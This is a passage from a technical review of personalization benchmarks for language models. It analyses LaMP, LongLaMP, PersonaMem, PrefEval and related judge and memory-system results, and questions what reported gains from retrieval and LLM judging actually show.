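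For the second measure, a different language model read samples of each blogger's writing, turned five stylistic traits into yes-or-no questions, and checked how many of the traits each new text had. It separately judged whether the blogger could have written the text. The third measure compared how often texts used 60 common function words, such as "the" and "but", an established marker of individual style.

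| Text | LUAR similarity | Traits matched | Judged same author | Function-word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.484 | 38% | 22% | 0.741 |
| Writing samples | 0.508 | 43% | 31% | 0.749 |
| Style description | 0.502 | 54% | 29% | 0.761 |
| Contrasting samples | 0.494 | 45% | 36% | 0.752 |
| Blogger's real posts | 0.756 | 43% | 30% | 0.742 |
| Other people's posts | 0.626 | 39% | 7% | 0.695 |

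On LUAR, every method's text was less similar to the blogger's writing than a random stranger's posts were, and the methods differed very little. On the trait measure, the style description clearly did best. Across the 1,000 texts, no two of the three measures had a correlation above 0.07.

Comparison with the blogger's real posts suggests that the trait score is the measure to distrust. Text written from a style description matched 54% of the traits, while the blogger's own posts matched only 43%. Sawant attributes this to the similarity between the method and the judge. One language model lists the striking features of the blogger's style and writes to that list, and another draws up a similar list and checks for it. The score then rewards following instructions, and real people don't show all their habits in every post. The list of traits was also unstable. When the judge drew up a new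 list for the same blogger, the overlap averaged only 0.22 on a scale where 1 means identical lists.

That instability could also explain the near-zero correlations. A measure that changes so much between runs can't correlate strongly with anything, so the result doesn't prove that all three measure different things.

LUAR scores might also reflect that a text is machine-written, rather than that it fails to match the person. Sawant argues against this because LUAR could tell which generated texts had the same target blogger with an AUC of 0.918, where 0.5 is chance. Some of that accuracy may come from bloggers returning to the same subjects. LUAR was much worse at matching generated texts to real bloggers, with an AUC of 0.632. These results most naturally suggest that prompting changes a model's style in a way that depends on the person, but the style remains recognizably the model's own.

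The gap also appeared in a smaller test with GLM-4 32B, another open model. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, and fine-tuning on one person's writing might do better than prompting. Nobody asked human readers whether the texts sounded like the bloggers.

When Sawant used the first sentence of the real post as the request, the judge accepted non-personalized text as the blogger's in 50% of cases, compared with 22% when the request was a neutral summary. The opening lines in LongLaMP's email requests probably have a similar effect.

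### Whether judges can spot misused information

Assistant benchmarks often use a judge to assess whether a reply made proper use of what the user had said before, which is harder than assessing whether two texts are similar. PrefEval's judge has a fairly simple version of this task because it only checks the reply against one known preference. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that have to work out from the conversation which information still applies.

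The benchmark has 403 scenarios, each with a history of about 27 turns, a new request and two replies. One reply uses the history properly, and the other contains a single planted error. In one scenario, a user who first insisted on online-only options later prefers a mix of online and in-person ones. A faulty reply might ignore the new preference, apply a restriction that belongs to something else, or follow the old rule.

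The judge sees one reply at a time and labels it as correct, as using too little of the relevant information, or as using information it shouldn't. Some replies make both errors, such as those that follow an outdated preference, and for these Liu and colleagues accept either error label.

The paper tested five language models and reports individual results for four, leaving out Claude Opus 4.6 because of release restrictions. Two people judged the replies from 100 of the scenarios under the same conditions. The table gives the share of errors each judge recognized and the share of good replies each wrongly rejected.

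| Judge | Too little use | Improper use | Wrong or misweighted information | All errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 68% | 26% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 58% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 55% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 29% | 1% |
| Human average | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 76% | 5.5% |

People were better overall, and far better at noticing when a reply ignored something relevant, but they were worse than Kimi K2.5 at recognizing improper use. Part of Kimi's advantage comes from objecting more often, since it also rejected a quarter of the good replies. Some cases of improper use also seem debatable, since the two human annotators recognized 62.5% and 50% of them.

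Across all 403 scenarios, the judges mislabeled 26.6% of the replies that used too little information as using information improperly. Marking the relevant turns in the history helped only slightly, so finding the evidence was not the main difficulty. This confusion would matter less for a benchmark that only counts bad replies than for one that reports whether a model personalizes too little or too much.

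The judges picked the good reply in 89% of cases when they saw it side by side with the bad one, but gave it the higher score in only 63% of pairs when they scored the replies separately. Separate scoring is closer to normal use, because an assistant's reply usually comes without a corrected version next to it. In the side-by-side test, the judges made the same choice in 90.5% of cases when the replies were swapped. That is much higher than the 22% and 12% implied by the older tests with Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. The judges are newer, but the pairs are also easier, because one reply in each contains a deliberate mistake.

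### Human choices for an invented person

People created the answer key for *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 8,298 items, each with a persona, a question and two answers. The tested model reads the whole item and picks the answer that better suits the persona, so it chooses a reply instead of writing one, as in PersonaMem.

The team expanded 20 real user profiles into 1,700 personas and used 200 of them in the benchmark. Nine annotators chose the answer that was most helpful and best fitted each persona. Easy items paired a chosen answer with a generic or unsuitable one. For the other items, language models rewrote answers to make them similar in quality, and the team rated difficulty by how much the annotators agreed, using Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. They classed pairs above 0.6 as medium and pairs between 0.4 and 0.6 as hard, and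 discarded the rest.

If kappa was calculated separately for each pair, with chance agreement set at 50%, these thresholds mean that all nine annotators agreed on the medium items, eight of nine agreed on the hard ones, and items with closer votes were left out. A typical annotator would then match the majority on about 89% of hard items.

GPT-4.1 had the highest overall accuracy, at 80.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The leading models scored around 90% on easy items and around 70% on hard ones. Models that reason at length did no better than others. The best dedicated reward model, a model trained to score answers, reached 79.0%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

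The items don't depend on a single sentence that a user happened to write, and agreement among nine people is a firmer basis for scoring than one LLM judge. But all nine were guessing what someone else would like. They may share assumptions about what a nurse or an engineer wants, and a model that reproduces those assumptions would score well.

### Which score supports which claim

Kumar and colleagues report that personalization raised LongLaMP scores by an average of 30.21% in ROUGE-1 and 47.5% in ROUGE-L. These gains are evidence that the model's wording moved closer to what people had written, but they don't measure how much more anyone would have liked the drafts. Some of the gain could come from learning the usual length and layout of a review, which the model could pick up from any reviewer's profile.

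ROUGE is most informative when the request already determines what the output should say, as in LaMP's tweet task, because outputs then differ mostly in wording. For other tasks, the right measure depends on what a researcher wants to claim. The measures below don't include user ratings, which a later section covers.

| Score | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE or METEOR | The profile brings the output closer to the user's own words | Whether the user would accept different words |
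| ExPerT | The output makes similar points to the user's text, in a similar style | Whether the user would accept different points |
| Needs covered, as in LaMP-QA | The answer addresses what the asker said they needed | Whether the advice is correct, concise or preferred |
| Authorship verification, with real posts for comparison | The text resembles the person's writing as closely as their other texts do | Whether the content is any good, and whether readers notice the resemblance |
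| An LLM judge's verdict on the use of history | The reply probably uses the user's information properly, if the judge has a low error rate on the same kind of mistake | Mistakes the judge tends to miss or misread |
| Choices that match annotators', as in PersonaFeedback | The model can tell which answer outsiders think suits a described person | Whether it can write such an answer, and what a real person would choose |

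## What retrieving a user's past writing and choices adds

In most results on LaMP and LongLaMP, the prompt includes only the few profile items that a retriever picks for the current request. Adding those items raises scores on nearly every task. But some of the increase has little to do with the particular user, and comes from including any example of the task or text on the same subject.

### From request to prompt

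Salemi and colleagues describe the procedure with three functions. The first, $\phi_q$, turns the request $x$ into a search query. The retriever $R$ ranks the items in the profile $P_u$ against that query and returns the top $k$. The last, $\phi_p$, combines those items and the request into a prompt:

$$\bar{x} = \phi_p\big(x,\ R(\phi_q(x), P_u, k)\big).$$

For LongLaMP's max-clique paper, the query is the title and the five keywords. The retriever scores the author's other papers against this query. The prompt contains the titles and abstracts of the best matches, followed by an instruction to use them to understand the author's style and language, and then the original request.

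Both benchmarks use BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. For a query $q$ and an item $d$, a common version is

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right) \frac{f_w\,(a+1)}{f_w + a\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/\bar{L}\right)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of items in the profile, $n_w$ the number that contain the word $w$, $f_w$ the number of times $w$ occurs in $d$, $|d|$ the length of $d$, and $\bar{L}$ the average length. The constants $a$ and $b$ are often 1.5 and 0.75.

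Suppose the author has 100 other papers, of which two contain "clique" and 60 contain "algorithm". The logarithm is 3.70 for "clique" and 0.51 for "algorithm", so a match on "clique" counts about seven times as much. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, so in a paper of average length, three uses count 1.67 times as much as one.

Contriever ranks items by how similar their embeddings are to the request's embedding. Its developers trained it on unlabelled text, treating two passages from the same document as a match and passages from different documents as mismatches. Recency ranking ignores the request and returns the user's latest items, which makes sense only in the time split. None of these methods checks whether an item improves the answer.

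The simplest way to use the retrieved items is to put them all in one prompt, which Salemi and colleagues call in-prompt augmentation. It works with any language model and needs no training, but the items have to share the available space. In these experiments, the request could take up to 256 of the 512 tokens, and the items split the rest equally. With four items, each got 64 tokens, less than half of a typical abstract. Raising $k$ therefore gave the model more items but less text from each.

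The alternative, fusion-in-decoder, avoids this problem. It needs an encoder-decoder model. The encoder reads the request $k$ times, each time with a different profile item, and the decoder draws on all $k$ readings as it writes the output. Salemi and colleagues used 16 items this way. The method requires training and doesn't work with most current language models, which have no separate encoder.

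Fusion-in-decoder did best on film tags, where it raised accuracy in the user split from 0.556 to 0.642. Sixteen past tags probably show a person's preferences better than four do. In-prompt augmentation scored higher on all four writing tasks.

### LaMP's average gains

Salemi and colleagues report that retrieval improved scores by an average of 12.2% for two models used without further training, FlanT5-XXL (an open model with 11 billion parameters) and GPT-3.5. It improved scores by 23.5% for FlanT5-base, a model with 250 million parameters that they fine-tuned on each task.

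The gains behind both averages vary widely between tasks. With one measure per task, the fine-tuned model's gains from in-prompt augmentation in the user split average 22.7%, close to the published figure. The gain was 55% for email subjects and 42% for citation choice, but it averaged 12.5% across the other five tasks and was under 4% for tweets, one of those five.

The gains also depend on the baseline, which is the same small model without a profile. For film tags, Salemi and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older and much simpler classifier, on the film descriptions alone. It reached an accuracy of 0.609 in the user split. FlanT5-base reached only 0.556 with its best in-prompt settings, even though that counts as a 19% gain from personalization. The simpler classifier may have benefited from films that recur across users.

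### What a random item shows

To find out how much of a gain comes from using the user's own data, Salemi and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned model randomly chosen items. They drew from the pooled profiles of all users in one test, so the item almost always belonged to another user, and from the user's own profile in another test.

For citation choice in the user split, the model scored 0.518 with no item, barely better than a coin toss. It scored 0.539 with a random item from anyone, 0.598 with a random item of the user's own, and 0.688 with the user's item that Contriever ranked first. Once the researchers had tuned the retriever and $k$, it scored 0.734 with four items. The total gain therefore splits into four steps:

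$$s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{none}} = (s_{\text{anyone}} - s_{\text{none}}) + (s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{anyone}}) + (s_{\text{match}} - s_{\text{own}}) + (s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{match}}).$$

The table applies this to all seven tasks, in hundredths of a point. "Best match" uses whichever of BM25 and Contriever did better with one item. For product ratings, the figures are reductions in average error, in hundredths of a star.

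| Task | Random item from anyone | User's own instead | Best match instead of random | Tuned settings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice | 2.1 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 21.6 |
| Film tag | −2.6 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Product rating | −1.1 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| News headline | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Paper title | −1.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Email subject | 9.4 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 20.8 |
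| Tweet paraphrase | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Email subjects gained almost as much in total as citation choice, but about 45% of their gain came from seeing anyone's email, while the equivalent share for citation choice was 10%. The ROUGE-1 score for email subjects rose from 0.379 with no item to 0.473 with anyone's email, 0.486 with a random email of the user's own, 0.586 with the best match and 0.587 after tuning. Even the 10% for citation choice may be chance, because all the results come from single runs and a difference of two points is within the margin of error for 2,500 test items. On the validation users, a random item from anyone raised citation accuracy by only 0.4 points.

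Replacing a random item from a stranger with a random item from the user's own history made a clear difference only for citations and film tags, where the target is a choice. On the writing tasks, it added 0.1 to 1.3 points. A person's style shows up whatever the subject, so a random sample of their writing should have helped more if these tasks mainly tested style. Most of the gain on headlines, titles and tweets came from retrieving a relevant item or adding more of them.

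The result for tweets is different under the time split. The model scored 3.1 points higher when given a random tweet by the user than when given a stranger's, which is more than half of the total gain of 5.4 points. It had trained on other tweets by the same people, so the sample may have helped it recognize the writer.

These controls still can't separate a person's preferences from the subjects they write about. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that another user's history differs in both. A paper picked at random from a chemist's history may help with that chemist's next citation because both are about chemistry. The best-match step has the same problem, since a relevant item from someone else might have helped just as much.

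The missing comparison is with a relevant item from another person. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* says a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues came closest to making it. They retrieved items matching the request from other users' profiles, which helped on two LaMP tasks and hurt on four. Relevance alone therefore doesn't explain all of the benefit, though it seems to explain some of it on certain tasks.

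### Where retrieved items do little or make things worse

Tweet paraphrasing was the only task on which retrieval lowered the ROUGE scores of both untrained models. In the user split, ROUGE-1 fell from 0.453 to 0.448 for FlanT5-XXL and from 0.399 to 0.390 for GPT-3.5, with similar drops in the time split. The losses are small, but this is the task in which the profile should matter most for style. BM25 and Contriever search for tweets on the same subject, which may not be the ones that best show how the person writes.

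For paper titles, adding a random item from the user's own history slightly lowered the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1, from 0.418 to 0.409, while adding BM25's best match raised it to 0.440. The model can learn little from one paper about how its author words titles in general, but a paper on the same problem may contain some of the terms in the new title.

With retrieved reviews, GPT-3.5's average error in predicting product ratings fell from 0.706 to 0.620 stars in the user split. But its root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, rose from 0.972 to 1.049, so more of its predictions were off by a wide margin.

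Retrieving more items can also lower scores. On LongLaMP's abstract-generation task, Kumar and colleagues found that one or two retrieved papers hardly changed the score of a fine-tuned FlanT5-base, but four lowered it sharply. ROUGE-1 fell from 0.367 without a profile to 0.320 with four papers in the user split, and from 0.347 to 0.254 in the time split.

The same four-item setting helped Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, so the problem is probably the small model. Its output also seems to have depended little on which papers it received. With four items, its scores for BM25 and Contriever differed by no more than 0.0006 on any LongLaMP task, although the two methods should often pick different items.

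For Reddit posts, retrieving one past post worked best. With Contriever as the retriever, Llama 2's validation score in the user split rose from 0.219 with no profile to 0.250 with one past post, then fell to 0.229 with four. With four posts chosen by BM25, the score was 0.206, lower than with no profile.

### LongLaMP's 169% gain

Kumar and colleagues report that retrieval raised ROUGE-L on emails by 169.4%. The table gives the user-split results behind that figure, for models without further training. Llama 2 was the only model they ran on the private emails.

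| Task | Model | Without profile | With retrieved items | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Llama 2 | 0.192 | 0.219 | +0.026 | +13.7% |
| Abstract | GPT-3.5 | 0.221 | 0.242 | +0.021 | +9.5% |
| Reddit post | Llama 2 | 0.111 | 0.126 | +0.015 | +13.4% |
| Reddit post | GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.137 | −0.003 | −2.1% |
| Product review | Llama 2 | 0.135 | 0.137 | +0.002 | +1.6% |
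| Product review | GPT-3.5 | 0.138 | 0.145 | +0.007 | +4.8% |
| Email | Llama 2 | 0.111 | 0.299 | +0.188 | +169.4% |

The email gain is large, but the percentage exaggerates it because the starting score is so low. LaMP's fine-tuned model gained more in absolute terms on email subjects, going from 0.358 to 0.575 in ROUGE-L, but that is a rise of only 61%. A high percentage gain also doesn't mean the result is good, since an email that scores 0.299 still differs from the real one in most of its words or their order.

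Small percentage gains can be misleading. The 4.8% rise on reviews is a change of less than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the time split, Llama 2's ROUGE-L on reviews fell by 2.6%.

The email result also accounts for most of LongLaMP's overall gains. The average gains quoted earlier, 30.21% in ROUGE-1 and 47.5% in ROUGE-L, weight the four tasks equally. Without emails, they would be about 8% and 7%.

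On LongLaMP's abstracts, as on LaMP-QA, a user's profile seems more helpful when compared with a stranger's profile than with no profile. Llama 2 scored 0.351 in ROUGE-1 with one of the user's papers, the same as with no profile, but 0.309 with a stranger's paper. It improved only with more of the user's papers, reaching 0.392 with four.

The published comparison for GPT-3.5 isn't like for like. Its captions specify one item per prompt, but the scores with retrieval for abstracts and reviews in the user split are identical to those from the main experiment, which used four items.

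### Why emails gain so much

The email tasks showed the largest gains on both benchmarks but, judging by the controls, for different reasons. When generating subject lines in LaMP, even another user's emails helped a great deal. In LongLaMP's email completion task, another user's emails made Llama 2 slightly worse, lowering ROUGE-1 from 0.177 to 0.162 in the user split and from 0.183 to 0.173 in the time split.

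The results don't necessarily conflict, since the models and tasks differ. The emails all come from one company, so a "stranger" in this data is also a colleague. A random email could contain product names or a subject-line format that colleagues share. That might help a model write a subject line of about seven words, but not the body of an email.

In LongLaMP's time split, retrieving a random email by the same sender raised ROUGE-1 from 0.183 to 0.272, and retrieving the best match raised it to 0.299. So about three-quarters of the gain came from having any of the sender's own emails. The user split can't be used to check this, because the two ROUGE scores in its equivalent row are identical to those without a profile, probably because of a copying error.

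The most likely explanation is that people repeat text from one email to the next, such as a signature or a standard closing. The ROUGE scores provide some indirect support for this. ROUGE-L, which accounts for word order, is usually well below ROUGE-1 in long texts. For Llama 2's abstracts with retrieved papers, it was 56% of ROUGE-1. For the emails, it was 63% without a profile and 86% with one. So most of the words that the personalized emails shared with the real ones were in the right order, as they would be if the model had copied whole passages.

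Neither Salemi and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues measured how often senders repeat themselves, so this remains a guess. The answer affects how much the gain is worth, because an email program can add the right signature and save its user some typing without a language model.

Messages from the same thread may also contribute to LaMP's gain on subject lines. The time split removes the later messages, and the gain in ROUGE-1 is much smaller with it, 0.068 compared with 0.208. But the time split also lets the model train on emails by the people it will be tested on, and its score without a profile rises from 0.379 to 0.479. Either this training or the removal of later messages could have reduced the gain.

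### Results with newer models

All of these results come from models released in 2022 and 2023. Later papers mostly use LaMP to compare personalization methods, and many leave out the model's score with no profile, so few directly test whether plain retrieval still helps.

*Less Is Personal* gave Qwen3.5-9B, a model released in 2026, a fixed number of items from the user's profile, chosen by Contriever. It combined the model's scores on the time-based split of six LaMP tasks into one quality index. It also counted how many outputs were worse than those the model produced without a profile.

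| Items | Quality index | Added tokens | Outputs made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.15 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 97.56 | 200 | 13.2% |
| 3 | 98.45 | 560 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | 918 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | 1,755 | 31.7% |

Retrieval still helped on average, and the first retrieved item accounted for more than half of the gain. Ten items used nearly twice as many tokens as five and gave a lower score. Even at the best setting, retrieval made nearly one in four outputs worse.

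The index rises 2.7%, from 96.15 to 98.71, but this isn't comparable with LaMP's 12.2% because the index combines measures with different scales. The index isn't comparable even across the paper's own tables, since another table lists plain Contriever retrieval with five items at a quality of 92.17.

*Less Is Personal* also ran the control missing from the original LaMP tests, replacing the user's records with other people's records that matched them in subject, length and relevance to the request. It then measured how likely the model was to write the user's real answer, using an average log-probability per token like the one in PersonaMem's generative setting.

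This average was 0.041 higher with the user's own profile than with no profile, so each token of the real answer became about 4% more likely. With matched records from other people on the same subject, the gain was 0.024, more than half as large. It was 0.012 with random people's records and only 0.005 with a stranger's whole profile.

That split is only a rough guide. The paper's method swaps one record at a time, so the user's remaining records may account for some of the 0.024. The profiles also appear to come from the paper's own selection system, trained to prefer records that help more than matched records from other people. With plain retrieval, the personal share might be smaller.

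Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the other direct test in *Fleet Pilot*, sampling 200 users for each of two tasks and splitting the data by time. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for ordinary prompts containing different numbers of past items.

| Items | LaMP headlines | LongLaMP abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.164 | 0.370 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.377 |
| 10 | 0.163 | 0.377 |

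With five items, headlines improved by 16% and abstracts by 8%, but with one item, headlines got slightly worse. On the original time split, models without further training gained 7% to 8% on headlines and 4% to 5% on abstracts, so the five-item results show no sign that the benefit has shrunk. However, the model dimensions Du and colleagues give fit an open model of about seven or eight billion parameters, which could be a few years older than the paper.

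*ClusterRAG* (2026) also found gains over a non-personalized prompt on citations, film tags and paper titles, using Qwen2-7B, a 2024 model. Its retrieval method draws on groups of similar users, so the result doesn't isolate the value of a person's own records.

Newer models do not do much better on LaMP's tasks. The next table compares scores on the time split when models are given retrieved items. The scores for the two older models come from Salemi and colleagues, who tuned the retriever for each task. Those for Qwen3.5-9B come from *Less Is Personal* and use five items chosen by Contriever.

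| Task | FlanT5-XXL | GPT-3.5 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice, accuracy | 0.636 | 0.634 | 0.645 |
| Film tag, accuracy | 0.396 | 0.466 | 0.498 |
| Product rating, average error (lower is better) | 0.299 | 0.603 | 0.314 |
| News headline, ROUGE-1 | 0.188 | 0.158 | 0.188 |
| Paper title, ROUGE-1 | 0.483 | 0.425 | 0.461 |
| Tweet paraphrase, ROUGE-1 | 0.440 | 0.382 | 0.488 |

Qwen3.5-9B clearly beats FlanT5-XXL only on film tags and tweets. Model size also made a modest difference. In *Less Is Personal*, moving from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to the 27-billion-parameter version improved the existing retrieval methods by 1.2 to 2.5 points in accuracy and 0.4 to 2.0 in ROUGE. A better model still can't easily predict which of several suitable headlines a journalist published, and five earlier headlines help only a little.

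The newer tests leave out the emails, so they can't show whether the largest of the original gains persists. They also don't include any of the leading commercial models of 2026. *Less Is Personal* gives no score for tweets without a profile, so it's unclear whether retrieval still makes the tweets worse.

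## Retrieval from conversations, and alternatives to retrieval

In LaMP and LongLaMP, past items usually look like the request. A researcher who needs a title for an abstract has a profile of abstracts and titles, so a search for similar items is likely to find something useful. But in a chat history, people reveal things about themselves while talking about something else, so the remark that matters later may not share any words with the request, or even be on the same topic.

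PersonaMem's yoga example has this problem. When the user who likes a fixed weekly class says they haven't had time to cook, a search for similar messages will favour old ones about recipes and restaurants. The yoga message is relevant because it shows a liking for routine, which the user never states. But it shares almost no words with the cooking message for BM25 to match, and an embedding model is unlikely to place the two close together.

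Similarity search also does not account for when a statement was made. If a user says "I like pizza" and later mentions an allergy test, a request for dinner ideas may match the pizza remark more closely, so the outdated preference can rank first.

### Five exchanges against a one-line reminder

PrefEval makes retrieval easier than this because the preference and the query belong to the same topic, while the filler comes from strangers' conversations about other things. Zhao and colleagues used an embedding model to find the five exchanges (a user message and its reply) most similar to the query, then gave these to the language model along with the query. The table shows the percentage of correct free-text replies across all 20 topics for this method and for the one-line reminder, both with explicit preferences. A dash means they report no result.

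| Model | 10 turns, reminder | 10 turns, retrieval | 70 turns, reminder | 70 turns, retrieval | 300 turns, reminder | 300 turns, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99 | 92 | 87 | 78 | 55 | 70 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 92 | 85 | 48 | 63 | 32 | 51 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 93 | 91 | 80 | 71 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 90 | 91 | 46 | 73 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 85 | 88 | – | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 85 | – | – | – | – |

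Zhao and colleagues conclude that retrieval did best for most models, but that the reminder did as well or better for Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8x7B. This exception holds at 10 and 70 turns, but at 300 turns retrieval beat the reminder by 15 points for Sonnet. With the reminder, the model still has to find the preference itself, which gets harder as the conversation grows. Between 10 and 300 turns, Sonnet's score fell 44 points with the reminder and 22 with retrieval.

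Retrieval also gets harder with distance, because the five exchanges are chosen from a larger pool. Five exchanges picked at random would include the preference about 45% of the time with ten turns of filler, but less than 2% of the time with 300 turns.

The retrieval prompt supplies retrieved text but also tells the model to "adhere to any preferences I've expressed", so comparing it with the reminder doesn't show the effect of the retrieved text alone. Llama 3 70B's large gain is especially hard to attribute to retrieval. The model scored 87% without retrieval when it criticized and revised its own answer, so it could evidently find the preference at that distance. The reminder's wording seems to have worked badly for it.

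About half of Sonnet's shortfall with retrieval at ten turns comes from two of the 20 topics. It scored 64% on restaurants and 63% on diet with retrieval, compared with 96% and 98% with the reminder.

When the preference was a passing remark in a chat about something else, retrieval scores at ten turns fell by 12 to 34 points, depending on the model. Such an exchange should be harder to find, but scores with the reminder also fell, by 6 to 31 points, so some of the difficulty is in recognizing the remark as a preference.

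Retrieving ten exchanges instead of five found the stated preference more often, but the replies didn't follow it any more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra exchanges distracted the model.

### Messages or extracted facts

In PersonaMem, most of the history concerns the same person, so a search can turn up more messages that are plausible but wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of retrieval with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on histories of 32,000 tokens. One retrieved the five messages most similar to the question. The other used Mem0, a memory system in which a language model records facts about the user turn by turn, and retrieved the five facts most similar to the question.

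Message retrieval and Mem0 both improved accuracy over giving the model the whole history. Accuracy rose most on queries that required recalling facts the user had shared or generalizing to new scenarios, and less on those that required recalling the reasons for a change. Message retrieval was more accurate than Mem0 on most query types, even though Mem0 needs many more model calls. With histories of 128,000 tokens, Jiang and colleagues tested only message retrieval, which again helped on most query types.

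The gain on new scenarios is surprising, because the yoga example belongs to that type. The way GPT-4o wrote the questions may explain it. Its instructions were to choose a different activity with a "mostly similar reason", so a request may contain words like "schedule" or "routine" that lead the search to the right message. Real users wouldn't reliably include such words. Or the models may have done so badly with the full history that even a poor search helped.

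*O-Mem*, an anonymous ICLR 2026 submission, gives an example of the detail that extraction loses. A user describes admiring a particular lamp and rug in a downtown antique store last Saturday, and the memory system records only that the user likes vintage home decor. That may be enough to recommend a chair, but if the user later asks for help finding "that lamp", the system has no record of the shop, the day or the lamp.

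As with PersonaMem-v2's written memory, the model has to select what to keep before it receives the request. It can also record a friend's love of sushi as the user's own, and later replies may repeat the mistake because the answering model doesn't have the original message. Retrieving that message at least lets the answering model check who wrote it.

The O-Mem paper tested its own memory system and four others on PersonaMem with GPT-4.1. A-Mem links interactions with similar content, MemoryOS sorts them by age and how often they come up, and LangMem is an open-source memory toolkit. The table gives accuracy in percent.

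| Query type | LangMem | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemoryOS | O-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall shared facts | 31 | 32 | 63 | 73 | 68 |
| Suggest new ideas | 25 | 15 | 28 | 17 | 22 |
| Track full preference evolution | 53 | 55 | 55 | 58 | 61 |
| Revisit reasons for a change | 82 | 81 | 86 | 79 | 90 |
| Recommend in line with preferences | 40 | 53 | 69 | 73 | 65 |
| Generalize to new scenarios | 9 | 58 | 58 | 56 | 74 |
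| Overall | 43 | 47 | 59 | 59 | 63 |

Mem0, which stores extracted facts, did badly at recalling facts. It was much closer to the others on the reasons for changes, perhaps because a reason such as an allergy is easier to preserve in a short statement than a passing detail is. All five systems did poorly at suggesting new ideas, which is understandable, since remembering what the user has mentioned does little to help find something they haven't.

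O-Mem's lead on new scenarios is smaller than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a set of 57 questions, of which O-Mem answered 42 correctly and Mem0 and A-Mem each answered 33, a difference of nine. The comparison also omits two important baselines, GPT-4.1 with the full history and GPT-4.1 with plain message retrieval.

The paper did test plain retrieval on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about conversations that average 300 turns. The benchmark scores word overlap with a reference answer, so it tests memory more than personalization. Retrieval from the raw messages scored 50.3, close to O-Mem's 51.7 and above LangMem's 48.7, MemoryOS's 38.6, A-Mem's 33.8 and Mem0's 25.4. The rival systems might do better if their own developers set them up, but they would have to improve a lot to justify their complexity on this test. O-Mem's clearest advantage over raw retrieval was that it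 used about 1,500 tokens per answer instead of 2,600 and took 2.4 seconds instead of 4.0.

O-Mem relies heavily on original messages. It finds them with a topic index and a word index that looks up the rarest word in the request, and it adds a written list of the user's traits and past events. With a fixed budget of 1,500 tokens, the topic index alone scored 46.1. Adding the word index raised the score to 50.1, and adding the list raised it to 51.7.

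### Training the retriever on results

A model might also make better use of a profile if it had a better retriever or received the profile's contents in a different way. *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods on LaMP. All the results below use FlanT5-XXL and the time split, and the retrieval methods use four items. The writing tasks are scored with ROUGE-1. Higher scores are better except for product ratings, which are scored by average error in stars.

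| Task | No profile | Contriever | Trained retriever | Retriever chosen per request | Weights tuned per user | PPlug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice | 0.502 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.506 | 0.700 |
| Film tag | 0.359 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.430 | 0.360 | 0.559 |
| Product rating | 0.308 | 0.299 | 0.290 | 0.264 | 0.301 | 0.242 |
| News headline | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.203 | 0.178 | 0.211 |
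| Paper title | 0.478 | 0.483 | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.478 | 0.487 |
| Tweet paraphrase | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.441 | 0.461 | 0.449 | 0.537 |

The trained retriever comes from *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*. Ordinary search engines learn from examples of relevant documents, but nobody knows in advance which of a person's papers will help a model write the next title. Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani therefore let the language model's results decide. They took the 16 items that Contriever ranked highest for a request, put each in the prompt on its own, and scored the output against the target. If $s_d$ is the score with item $d$, the retriever should select that item with probability

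$$p(d) = \frac{e^{s_d}}{\sum_{d'} e^{s_{d'}}}.$$

Training adjusts the retriever until its own probabilities come closer to these. The language model stays unchanged.

Suppose only one of the 16 items leads to the right citation. It scores 1 and the rest score 0, so its target probability is $e/(e+15) = 0.15$, compared with 0.06 for each of the others. ROUGE gives the retriever much less to learn from. A past headline that raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30 gets a target only about 11% higher than the others. This may help explain why training added 3.2 points on citation choice but only 0.4 on headlines. It can't be the whole explanation, because film tags didn't improve at all, even though they are also either right or wrong.

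A second version uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the retriever when the item it picks leads to a better output than Contriever's original first choice. This version did better than the first on ratings, headlines and tweets, but worse on citations, film tags and email subjects.

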